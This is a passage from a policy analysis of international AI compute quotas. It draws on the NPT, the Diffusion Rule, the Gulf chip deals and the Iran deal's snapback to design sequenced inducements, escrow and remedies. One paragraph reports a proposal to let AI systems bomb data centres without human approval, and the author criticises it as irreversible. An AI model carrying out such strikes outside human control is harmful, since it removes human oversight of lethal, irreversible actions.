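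A shared pool of compute could reduce this problem. GovAI's report compares it to CERN, the European laboratory where many countries share the cost of physics equipment. Suppose 40 countries own 400,000 H100-equivalents at several sites and vote on how to divide the computing time. No single government could cut off a member, and the erosion ratio would be zero if the chips counted towards the members' quotas. The hardware would cost about $12.4 billion at the earlier price. The countries hosting the sites could still seize the chips, so the members would want to spread them out.

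### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines benefits for members with restrictions on non-members. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise gain little, and coordinate export controls so that non-members couldn't build dangerous systems. Recipients would help design the benefits from the start and could choose among subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash.

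*Chips for Peace*'s method of recruiting members could support a cap on national compute, though the proposal doesn't include one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter version called the Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate couldn't import advanced chips.

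Making chip imports conditional on accepting a quota works mainly by making refusal worse. Suppose a country values life under its quota at 45 and unrestricted chip imports at 50. It would want a payment of at least 5 to join. If refusing meant losing its imports, and it valued that outcome at 10, it would join without payment. If it could buy Chinese chips that were nearly as good, refusal might be worth 48, and it would want a payment of at least 3.

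O'Keefe's argument relied on the United States and its allies contributing more than 90 percent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. China's progress in making chips weakens that position, but if a cap included China, both main suppliers would be on the same side and other countries would have almost nowhere else to buy.

If the two largest holders of compute threatened to deny chips to every country that refused their terms, the threat would be very effective but also widely resented. A country that joined only because it had no alternative would have little reason to report a hidden data centre on its territory. It might sign because of the threat, but its cooperation with inspectors would probably depend on the benefits it received.

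O'Keefe also warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep its chips or model weights. A country with few engineers could do less with them than China could, but it could sell them to someone else.

### What the nuclear bargain delivered

The NPT, in force since 1970, made a similar offer to many countries at once. It promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections. Article IV recognised their right to use this technology peacefully and committed members to share it as fully as possible, with particular regard to developing countries. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides part of that help, such as equipment and training for treating cancer with radiation.

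Researchers disagree about whether nuclear assistance spread nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists and supplying research reactors seemed to raise the risk.

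Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received more sensitive help, meaning weapon designs, bomb-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that IAEA assistance also carried a proliferation risk when it concerned the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and the processing of used fuel.

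One objection to all these findings is that interest in a bomb may lead governments to seek more civilian help, rather than the help creating the interest. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that civilian nuclear power also has political effects that discourage weapons programmes. It attracts attention that makes a secret programme easier to detect, and it gives a country more to lose from sanctions.

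The evidence against sharing enrichment and plutonium technology seems much stronger than the evidence against sharing nuclear medicine. This fits the earlier ranking of AI transfers, in which narrow medical models were the safest and training algorithms the riskiest. Miller's argument also suggests that an inspected data centre might make a country's AI work easier to monitor.

Many developing countries complain that the nuclear powers didn't keep their side of the NPT bargain. Supplier governments restricted enrichment and plutonium technology after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the IAEA's technical cooperation relies largely on voluntary contributions. Suppliers can reply that Article IV never promised any particular technology. But in 2008 they exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from their main restriction on nuclear trade. This let India keep its nuclear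 weapons and still obtain the civilian technology that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get.

An AI agreement could avoid some of this resentment by specifying how much compute or money each member would receive and funding it through compulsory contributions, as the ozone treaty does. It would also have to prevent suppliers from offering non-members better terms. This may be the hardest part, because the largest suppliers will always have other reasons to favour a particular country.

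### The Diffusion Rule as a quota

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came close to a worldwide system of compute quotas, although the United States imposed it without asking the countries concerned. The rule let 18 close allies buy American chips freely and continued to deny chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. All other countries formed a middle group, where the limits depended on the buyer. The figures below come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

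| Buyer | Limit in H100-equivalents | Counts towards the country's ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| A company placing small orders | About 1,700 a year | No |
| All ordinary buyers in a country together | 50,000 for 2025–2027, or 100,000 with a government agreement | Yes |
| A local company with approved security | 320,000 over two years | No |
| A trusted American or allied company | 7 percent of its worldwide AI compute in any one country | No |

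The 50,000-chip ceiling was therefore much looser than it looked. Suppose a country had one approved local company and one trusted American cloud provider that owned 3 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Not counting small orders, the country could receive 50,000 chips for ordinary buyers, 320,000 for the local company and 210,000 for the American provider, or 580,000 in total.

A government agreement would have raised that total by less than 9 percent. In return, the government had to align its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with Washington's, and its companies still had to pay for the chips. Using the earlier estimate of net value, the extra 50,000 chips would be worth about $415 million a year. That might attract a country with no approved company, but it gave a country with several little reason to sign.

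The ordinary ceiling also did not vary with population, so it allowed one chip for every 28,000 people in India and one for every eight in Iceland. The Carnegie Endowment expected India to reach its limit quickly. India and Israel both complained about being excluded from the group of favoured allies. A country could improve its position by cooperating, but the rule contained no explicit route into that group.

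No one could plan far ahead under the rule either. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that annual reviews would set the limits after 2027, well within the working life of a data centre. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

### The Gulf agreements

That month, Trump announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both countries had the money and energy for large data centres, but since 2023 they had needed American licences for advanced chips. The first phase of the Saudi agreement was to let Humain, a new state-backed company, buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. Reports suggested that G42, the UAE's leading AI company, might receive the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027.

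In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) considered tens of thousands of chips a manageable risk. They thought more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres, and that a million at one company could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

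The first large approvals were much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the figure Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy use for the similar GB200, each company could buy up to about 87,500 H100-equivalents, or twice that if the department counted a module with two processors as one chip. Both figures are well below the 320,000 that an approved company could have bought under the Diffusion Rule.

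The UAE then obtained much better terms. In July 2026, Washington removed it from two restricted country groups and let approved companies there buy advanced chips without a licence. A Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, says G42 can buy freely for at least nine months and American companies such as Microsoft no longer face limits on chips for their data centres in the UAE. The change set no numerical ceiling comparable to the Diffusion Rule's.

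In return, the UAE fought alongside the United States against Iran, carrying out dozens of airstrikes, and promised to invest $1.4 trillion in America. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, earlier licences had required it to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Tom's Hardware says such terms would double other buyers' hardware costs, but this seems too high because the investor owns the American assets and may profit from them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that Gulf investment pledges often include projects already under way, so the United States may have received less than the headline figures suggest.

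In January 2025, G42's controlling figure, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of a cryptocurrency company started by Trump's family. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. A later administration that agreed with the critics might reconsider the UAE's access.

### Who gains from bargaining alone

The UAE almost certainly gained more by bargaining alone than it would have under the Diffusion Rule, at least while its new status lasts. Saudi Arabia's result is less clear. It has received chips, but Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other Middle Eastern state, including Saudi Arabia and Israel, has the UAE's status.

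Most other middle-group countries had faced no ceiling before the rule, so they gained from its disappearance without bargaining. Washington can take that freedom away, and in November 2026 it extended licence requirements to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. A poor country without military bases or a sovereign wealth fund has little to offer in exchange for an exemption, so it might prefer even a modest published quota to a negotiation it would probably lose.

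The Carnegie Endowment warns that American officials couldn't handle dozens of separate technology deals while assessing thousands of licences. It prefers a system of country groups with room for individual agreements.

The UAE's success is a bad precedent for a compute cap. A government that expects better terms from a private deal will hold out, and its neighbours will then ask for the same terms. Washington also gave the UAE its best access to chips in return for help in a war and for other strategic reasons, without requiring it to limit its total compute. If countries can get chips in return for military support or investment, they have less reason to accept a quota to get them.

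A cap would need to count any chips supplied under bilateral deals toward each country's quota. The United States could still offer an ally faster delivery, lower prices or military equipment, but it could offer additional compute only by giving up part of its own allocation. That may be reason enough for an American president to resist the rule.

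## Ordering the steps and withdrawing benefits: the Iran nuclear deal

When a state gives up compute in return for benefits, one side has to act first and risk getting nothing back. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), handled this more carefully than the North Korean deal, whose reactors ran years late. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. In return, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions in a fixed order. The deal also included snapback, a rule that could restore UN sanctions quickly without a new vote to restore them.

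### Four dates

The deal's timetable, published by the EU's diplomatic service as EEAS's *Annex V*, tied each side's steps to four dates.

| Date | Iran | The other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | Begins reducing its nuclear programme | Sign sanctions relief that will take effect later |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | Has completed its first set of steps, as IAEA inspectors confirm | Lift most nuclear-related sanctions the same day |
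| Transition Day, planned for October 2023 | Asks its parliament to ratify wider inspection rights | The EU lifts more sanctions; the US administration asks Congress to end those it has been waiving |
| Termination Day, planned for October 2025 | | The Security Council closes the Iranian nuclear file; the EU lifts its remaining nuclear sanctions |

On Adoption Day, the United States and the EU published the legal framework for sanctions relief, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect* (2015). Iran then spent 90 days removing equipment, knowing that the relief was already prepared and depended only on the inspectors' report.

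The deal, attached to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges at its main enrichment plant. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent (a bomb needs about 90 percent) and keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also had to pour concrete into the core vessel of a reactor that could have made plutonium, a step it couldn't easily undo. But it could put its surplus centrifuges in monitored storage, so it could bring them back into use if the sanctions relief stopped.

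The American commitments were easier to reverse. The president waived the sanctions laws, which stayed on the books, and promised to ask Congress for a permanent change only after eight years. A successor could therefore end the relief by letting the waivers lapse. The relief mainly covered sanctions on non-American companies. Most American companies still couldn't trade with Iran, although the United States allowed sales of passenger aircraft and imports of carpets and food.

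Snapback was due to expire in October 2025, before the obligations it enforced. Iran's limit on centrifuges ran until January 2026 and its limits on enrichment and stockpiles until January 2031, so some obligations would have lasted more than five years without snapback. The three European governments therefore had to use snapback by October 2025 or lose it. A compute agreement should keep its remedies in force for as long as the quotas last.

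### How snapback got around the veto

New UN sanctions need nine of the 15 votes in the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran from new sanctions. Resolution 2231 avoided this by making the Council vote on whether to continue the relief:

1. A government that thinks another has broken the deal complains to a joint commission. The commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board have up to 35 days to settle the dispute.
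2. If they fail, the government notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council votes within 30 days on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
4. If the Council doesn't adopt the draft, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again after the thirtieth day.

If 14 Security Council members want to continue the relief but the United States vetoes the draft resolution, the sanctions return. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* points out that a permanent member could even propose the draft itself and then veto it.

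To reassure companies, the resolution exempted contracts they had signed before sanctions returned. But the exemption covered only business that was also consistent with the old sanctions resolutions, so it was much narrower than it sounds.

### From compliance to snapback

Until 2018, the IAEA found that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, though it twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use. The economic benefits were disappointing because governments had lifted some sanctions but couldn't make private companies trade with Iran. Most large European banks stayed away because other American sanctions remained in force and they feared fines or losing access to the dollar.

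Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, including those on foreign companies that did business with Iran. Iran had received less than two and a half years of sanctions relief. The European governments stayed in the deal and in January 2019 set up a company, INSTEX, to settle trade with Iran without dollars. But European companies had far more to lose in the American market than they could gain in Iran, and INSTEX completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before closing in 2023.

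Iran waited a year and then broke its limits in stages. In July 2019, it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment. That November, it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site where the deal banned enrichment. In February 2021, it stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal, and two months later it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. By late 2025, its stockpile had reached nearly 50 times the limit, according to IAEA findings in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025).

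The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it argued that the resolution gave it a permanent right to do so and that it had withdrawn only from a "non-binding political arrangement". Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) says other Council members widely rejected this argument because the United States was no longer a participant in the deal.

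In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to extend the resolution if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They were not satisfied with Iran's response and notified the Council on 28 August. On 19 September, four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, so the draft would have failed even without a veto. China and Russia proposed a six-month extension, which the Council didn't adopt either.

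A UN briefing dates the return of sanctions to 27 September, while the Arms Control Association dates it to 28 September. The 30 days ended at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, when it was still the evening of the 27th in New York.

### The legal objections of Iran, Russia and China

Iran argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback because they had broken their own promises by failing to deliver the economic benefits and keeping some national sanctions past Transition Day. The Europeans replied that they kept those sanctions because Iran was breaking the deal. The resolution doesn't take snapback away from a participant that is itself in breach, so Iran's argument depends on general principles of law and fairness.

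Russia objected to the procedure in a letter of August 2025, which the United Nations (2025) circulated. It argued that snapback has to start with the deal's own dispute process, and that the joint commission had never agreed to begin that process. The Europeans answered that they had begun it in January 2020.

The deal lets any participant refer a dispute and requires consensus only to extend the deadlines, so Russia's claim about the commission looks weak. But the Europeans suspended the dispute process in 2020, and a complaining government is supposed to describe its efforts to exhaust that process, so Russia's objection has some merit under the deal. The Europeans have the better case under the resolution, because its legally binding part requires only a notification from a participant that believes another is in significant breach.

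China warned that snapback would damage diplomacy. It then joined Iran and Russia in calling the notification "null and void", and the three governments said the whole resolution had expired on 18 October. In December 2025, they still disagreed with the Europeans, who maintained that the old sanctions were in force. Snapback got around the Russian and Chinese vetoes, but it couldn't make either country enforce the sanctions. It didn't resolve the wider conflict either, and by July 2026 the UAE had won its special access to American chips by joining a US war against Iran.

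### A remedy for only one side

When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran had no comparable way to respond. Iran was also a participant, so under the resolution's wording it could have notified the Council of the American breach. The Council would then have voted on whether to continue sanctions relief, and an American veto would have restored UN sanctions on Iran.

The promises also differed in legal strength. Snapback was part of a binding Security Council resolution, but the United States had promised only its "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal, in a text it later called non-binding.

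The deal let Iran stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if a dispute remained unresolved, and Iran announced in advance that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds for doing so. But the Europeans could then call this significant non-performance, so Iran's only remedy exposed it to the penalty. Iran also went much further than a proportionate response, since enriching to 60 percent did little for its economy and brought its uranium close to bomb grade. The deal did not specify how far Iran could expand its programme in response to a given loss of sanctions relief, so each side could claim that the other had gone too far.

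Neither sanctions nor bombs could remove what Iranian engineers had learned from running advanced centrifuges. Under a compute agreement, training methods and distilled models would be just as hard to take away. If the state receiving compensation stopped building data centres for three years and the deal then collapsed, it could resume construction but not recover the three years of research it had lost.

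### Why Washington and Beijing would resist the same rule

All 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the five with vetoes, voted for Resolution 2231 (UN Security Council 2015, meeting record). But the sanctions could fall only on Iran. Under the resolution, the deal also sets no precedent for other states.

No UN sanctions exist against the United States or China, so a snapback rule would have nothing to restore. The Security Council would first have to write sanctions and suspend them, and either country could veto that. If both consented, each would give the other the power to trigger UN sanctions against it. If Washington accused China of exceeding its compute quota, for example, it could end the suspension with its veto, even if every other member wanted to continue it. Beijing would reasonably fear that Washington might do this during a crisis over Taiwan, and Washington would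 have similar fears about Beijing.

Enforcement would also be difficult, because many governments could stop trading with Iran at a modest cost, but few could do without trade with China or the United States. The remedies in a compute agreement would therefore have to rely mostly on what each side controls directly or deposits in advance.

### What a provider can withdraw

| Inducement | What the provider can take back | How fast | Who decides |
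|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Future deliveries only | At once for new sales | The exporting government |
| Chips with on-chip licences | Use of the chips, if the licence can't be bypassed | Within 90 days, if licences last that long | Whoever holds the licence keys |
| Hosted model access | Future use, but not saved answers or distilled models | Within hours | The company or its government |
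| Tariff cuts | Future savings | Days to weeks | The president or Congress; courts can intervene |
| Cash | Instalments not yet paid | At the next payment date | The payer, or an escrow agent |
| Know-how | Future teaching only | Never, for what the recipient has learned | Nobody |

It makes sense to exchange reversible benefits for reversible restraint. Hosted model access can begin when the recipient seals its surplus chips, because the provider can end the access and the recipient can break the seals. Payments the provider can't recover should wait until the recipient destroys chips. If the provider shares valuable training methods at all, it should do so last.

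The Iranian case also suggests measuring benefits by what a state actually receives. An American licence to sell H200s to China does little good if Nvidia stops shipping them, just as permission to trade with Iran did little good when banks wouldn't handle the transactions. An agreement could promise a minimum number of chips or hours of computing service, and treat any shortfall as a failure to deliver, even if a private company caused it. The shortfall wouldn't count if Beijing itself blocked the imports.

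### A five-step sequence

Suppose the smaller state now holds 8 million H100-equivalents and must cut its stock to 5 million, while the larger state may hold 15 million. The following sequence lets each side respond at every step.

| Step | Smaller state | Larger state | Remedy if the larger state fails | Remedy if the smaller state fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations | Lists its chips, data centres and chip factories | Does the same, signs delayed tariff cuts and funds an escrow account | The smaller state withdraws | The orders lapse and the deposit goes back |
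| 2. Inspections | Lets inspectors count its chips | Does the same and opens hosted models to civilian users | Inspectors leave | Model access stops |
| 3. Sealing | Seals 3 million surplus chips | Stops at 15 million; tariff cuts start when inspectors confirm the seals | After 30 days, the smaller state may break the seals | After 30 days, tariffs return |
| 4. Retirement | Destroys the sealed chips in six batches | Pays a sixth of the one-off payment for each batch | The smaller state keeps the remaining chips | The remaining money stays in escrow |
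| 5. Continuing benefits | Stays within 5 million | Stays within 15 million and pays every month | Escrow pays, and the smaller quota rises | Benefits fall in proportion to the excess |

With six equal batches, as in the earlier example of sealed chips, the smaller state risks at most 10 of its total loss of 60 at a time. A neutral bank can reduce this risk further by holding the payment for each batch before the destruction starts and releasing it when inspectors confirm that the batch has been destroyed.

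The smaller state is most exposed at the fifth step, when its surplus chips are gone. Under the remedy suggested earlier for tariffs, its quota would rise by 100,000 H100-equivalents for each month of missed payments. A higher quota helps only if the state can still get chips. Factories that make 1 million a year, or about 83,000 a month, could nearly keep up with the increases. The larger state would have to let those factories keep running under inspection, even though the smaller state could also use them to cheat.

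The remedies also have to work faster than snapback, which could take 65 days, 35 for the dispute process and 30 at the Security Council. A cheating state would need about 46 days to finish the training run of 10^27 operations described earlier. Inspectors would therefore need the power to halt a suspicious run within hours, while the dispute over tariffs and payments could follow a slower procedure.

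### How much money to put in escrow

Escrow gives the smaller state an income while it rebuilds, so the deposit should last about as long as rebuilding would take. Replacing 3 million chips at 1 million a year takes three years. If the agreement pays $8.3 billion a year, the amount justified earlier by past holdings and advanced projects, the deposit should be about $24.9 billion. A deposit covering one year would run out when the state had replaced only a third of its chips.

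Where the money is held matters as much as the amount. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue moved to restricted accounts in Qatar. A month later, after Hamas attacked Israel, the United States and Qatar reportedly agreed not to let Iran spend it. A bank in a third country is not very neutral if it needs access to dollars that the payer can threaten to cut off.

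The parties could split the deposit equally between banks in the two countries. Each bank would release its half only on instructions from the inspectors, and each government could seize only the half on its own territory. The smaller state would then be sure of about a year and a half of payments. The larger state would take a similar risk, because the smaller one could seize the half on its territory without retiring any chips.

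### Plan A's threat to destroy compute

Plan A goes much further and gives each side power over the other's compute. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal broke down, the data centres built under it would be destroyed. Each government would hold kill switches for its rival's chips, or the two countries would build in third countries, where the data centres could be destroyed without killing anyone. The United States would build in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build in Canada. Forethought adds that the chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival.

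This would let the smaller state punish a payer that left, which Iran had no way to do. But Forethought doubts that the threat would work. In nuclear deterrence, a government holds back from attacking because it expects retaliation, whereas under Plan A, a government that discovers a breach is supposed to destroy its rival's data centres even though it expects to lose its own. It might also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could replace those data centres, which would destroy much of the economy too.

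The threat would be weakest if China made it. If the United States broke the deal in 2040, China could punish it only by going back from more than half of American compute to the one-tenth it had before the deal, which would again leave the smaller party worse off relative to its rival.

Failure would also be more dangerous than before the deal, because Plan A builds so much compute. Forethought cites the planners' estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. With the scenario's growth in compute, an explosion would be 25 times faster by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Even a dispute procedure of a few days would then be too slow to help.

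A critic of the AI Futures Project worries that governments might use the threat to destroy data centres for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' data centres in a dispute unrelated to AI. The evidence would also be ambiguous, because experts could disagree for weeks about whether a training run was dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. The critic also complained that the plan lacked decision procedures. One of the planners replied that they had deliberately left this open and would accept a better procedure, but that even their loose arrangement would be better than no deal.

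Forethought suggests overcoming hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation without human approval. Snapback was also automatic, in that sanctions returned unless the Council voted otherwise. But automatic penalties are much safer when they are reversible, and a mistaken bombing can't be undone in the way that the Council can lift sanctions.

The "continue" messages are therefore the most useful part of the idea, because withholding them could pause chips without destroying them. They have the same weaknesses as other on-chip controls, and Forethought warns that a state planning to cheat might secretly disable the mechanism beforehand. The two governments could each test the messages on 500,000 H100-equivalents. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, a mistaken 30-day shutdown would cost each side about $720 million in lost rent, which could be repaid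 from an escrow account.

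## Assembling and checking a package

In the running example, the smaller state gives up 3 million H100-equivalents and accepts a quota of 5 million, against its rival's 15 million. It loses 60 units: 25 economic, 20 in independent research, and 15 in military strength and control. If the 25 economic units are worth the net price calculated earlier, $24.9 billion a year, one unit is worth about $1 billion a year over a five-year agreement. The other 35 units have no market price.

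A payer should start with inducements that restore little compute and that the recipient can rely on, and add riskier ones only if the offer is still not enough. The ratings below are rough judgements about an offer to China.

| Inducement | Value to the recipient | Credibility | Cap erosion | Speed of withdrawal | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits on forces | High: they reduce a military threat | High: a breach takes visible construction | None in compute | Months to years | Both governments, and allies that host bases |
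| Shared veto over large training runs | High: it gives lasting leverage | Moderate: the chips must enforce it | None | At once, if someone bypasses the controls | Both governments and AI companies |
| Narrow medical models and reports of software flaws | Low: China can build similar tools | High: the recipient can test them | Close to zero | Hours for hosted models, never for repaired flaws | AI companies |
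| Tariff cuts | Medium: exports to America limit the gain | Low by executive order, higher by statute | Close to zero: exporters get the money | Days to weeks | The president, or Congress for a lasting cut |
| Cash in escrow | Medium: it covers only the commercial loss | High for money already deposited | Low to moderate: it frees other funds | At the next payment date | Congress and the bank's host |
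| Written security promises | Low: China would distrust them | Low: a leader can break them overnight | None | At once | The president, plus the Senate for a treaty |
| Chips within the quota | Low to medium: better memory and software | Low: Washington can revoke licences | Low: retirements offset imports | At once for new sales | Washington, Beijing, Nvidia, Taiwan and South Korea |
| Energy equipment | Low: China makes its own | Moderate: each unit is useful on arrival | Low unless the deal collapses | Years, by withholding parts | Manufacturers |
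| Metered model access | Medium: it suits economic uses | Low: one order can stop it | Moderate: some help reaches AI developers | Hours | Washington, Beijing and AI companies |
| Chips outside the quota | High: they suit any use | High after delivery | High: each adds to the total | Never for delivered chips | The same as for chips within the quota |
| Chipmaking equipment | High: it speeds later growth | Moderate: machines need servicing | High if the deal collapses | Months to years | Washington, the Netherlands and Japan |
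| Model weights and training methods | High: they save years of research | High after delivery | Very high: the recipient can copy them | Never | Washington and AI companies |
| Fewer arms for Taiwan | High, though Beijing thinks Washington owes it this | Low: a later president can resume sales | None in compute, but war becomes likelier | At the next arms sale | The president and Congress; Taiwan has no vote |

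### Two packages compared

The first package relies on compute. In the first year, the smaller state receives 500,000 chips outside its quota and unrestricted access to American models running on 600,000 H100-equivalents. The chips restore a sixth of the compute it gave up, so they are worth 10 units and have an erosion ratio of 0.17. Model access adds about 25 units, mostly by covering the rest of the economic loss. By the earlier estimates, access restores 600,000 H100-equivalents directly and another 600,000 by helping Chinese researchers. This raises the package's erosion ratio to 0.57, before counting any distillation.

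The second package has four parts:

- Limits on the forces that could hunt the smaller state's missile submarines. Suppose it values these at 35, more than the military part of its loss, because the submarines were already in danger before the quota.
- A 20-point tariff cut on $249 billion of exports, fixed by statute and worth 25.
- Metered access to models at least a year old, running on 300,000 H100-equivalents and open only to civilian users outside the AI industry. This covers half the economic loss, or 12.5.
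- Imports of a million H200s within the quota over five years, free of the 25 percent charge. The state destroys an equal amount of domestic capacity. Suppose this is worth 3.

The next table multiplies the value of each promise by the share the smaller state expects to receive. That share is 54 percent for licences and model access, assuming, as before, that a promise has an 80 percent chance of surviving each year. It is 86 percent for tariffs, assuming a 95 percent chance.

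| | Promised value | Share expected | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First package** | | | |
| Chips outside the quota | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Unrestricted access | 25 | 54% | 13.5 |
| Total | 35 | | 22.5 |
| **Second package** | | | |
| Physical limits | 35 | 90% | 31.5 |
| Tariff cuts | 25 | 86% | 21.5 |
| Metered access | 12.5 | 54% | 6.8 |
| Imports within the quota | 3 | 54% | 1.6 |
| Total | 75.5 | | 61.4 |

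The smaller state would refuse the first package and narrowly accept the second, even though the first restores more than five times as much compute. Adding enough compute to make the first package acceptable would defeat the cap.

The larger state also does better with the second package. It gains 100 from the smaller state's restraint. Under the first package, it loses about 57 to erosion and 11 to hosted computing, which leaves 32. Under the second, it loses about 25 to tariff cuts (half the lost revenue stays with American importers), 7 to model access and waived chip fees, an assumed 10 to the military limits and 10 to erosion, which leaves 48.

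The value of the military limits is the least certain figure. If Beijing valued them at only 15, the second package would be worth about 43 and would fail. American negotiators could learn more by offering two versions, one with stricter military limits and one with larger tariff cuts, and seeing which Beijing prefers.

### If either side breaks the deal

Suppose the larger state stops paying after two years. By then the smaller state has lost 24 units and, under the first package, received 14 units of benefit. It keeps the extra chips and anything it has distilled, and with factories making a million H100-equivalents a year, it can return to 8 million in two and a half years.

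Under the second package, the smaller state has received 30, which is more than it has lost so far, but it needs three years to rebuild. The military limits would still protect it during that time if the larger state needed longer to build ships than the smaller state needed to build data centres.

Suppose the smaller state cheats after two years by secretly running a million extra H100-equivalents, which are worth 12 units to it over the remaining three years. Under the first package, the larger state can withdraw only model access, worth 15 units over that time, so cheating benefits the smaller state unless inspectors have at least an 80 percent chance of catching it. Under the second, the larger state can withdraw tariff cuts, model access and chip sales worth about 24 units together, so the required chance falls to about 50 percent.

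The cheater would have 6.5 million under the first package and 6 million under the second, so either way it would reach the 6 million that the larger state feared in the earlier example. A better package makes cheating less attractive, but the larger state still needs inspectors who can find the hidden chips quickly.

### What an American president can promise

A president can't bind himself or his successor with an export licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the agency may revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice. It can do so for foreign policy reasons even if nobody has broken the rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2011).

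Congress can limit this discretion, because the president's power over these exports comes from statutes. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes a January version of the AI Overwatch Act that would give Congress 30 days to block sales of H200-class chips to China, cancel existing licences for those chips, and prohibit sales of more powerful ones. The review power might have little effect. Khawam notes that Congress has considered about 300 resolutions against arms sales under a similar procedure and has never blocked a sale that way. The prohibition would be much harder for a president to get around.

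The bill may soon become law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips. Congress could also use a statute to make chip sales more reliable, though the current bills don't do this. For example, it could require the Commerce Department to license a fixed number of chips within China's quota as long as inspectors certified compliance.

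A president who cuts tariffs also leaves his successor with the means to raise them again. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime and needs authority from Congress. The Supreme Court left several such authorities untouched. One allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days, and others cover national security and unfair trade practices.

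The legal form of the deal determines who can end it:

| Form | What it takes | Who can end the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Executive promise | The president's signature | Any president, at once |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president alone |
| Agreement with an implementing statute | A majority in each house, and normally the president's signature | The president can leave the agreement, but only Congress can repeal the statute |
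| Contract with a company | The company's consent | The company, at the price of damages, or a government order |

The Iran deal was an executive promise. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) notes that if the deal wasn't legally binding, no law stopped a president from leaving it.

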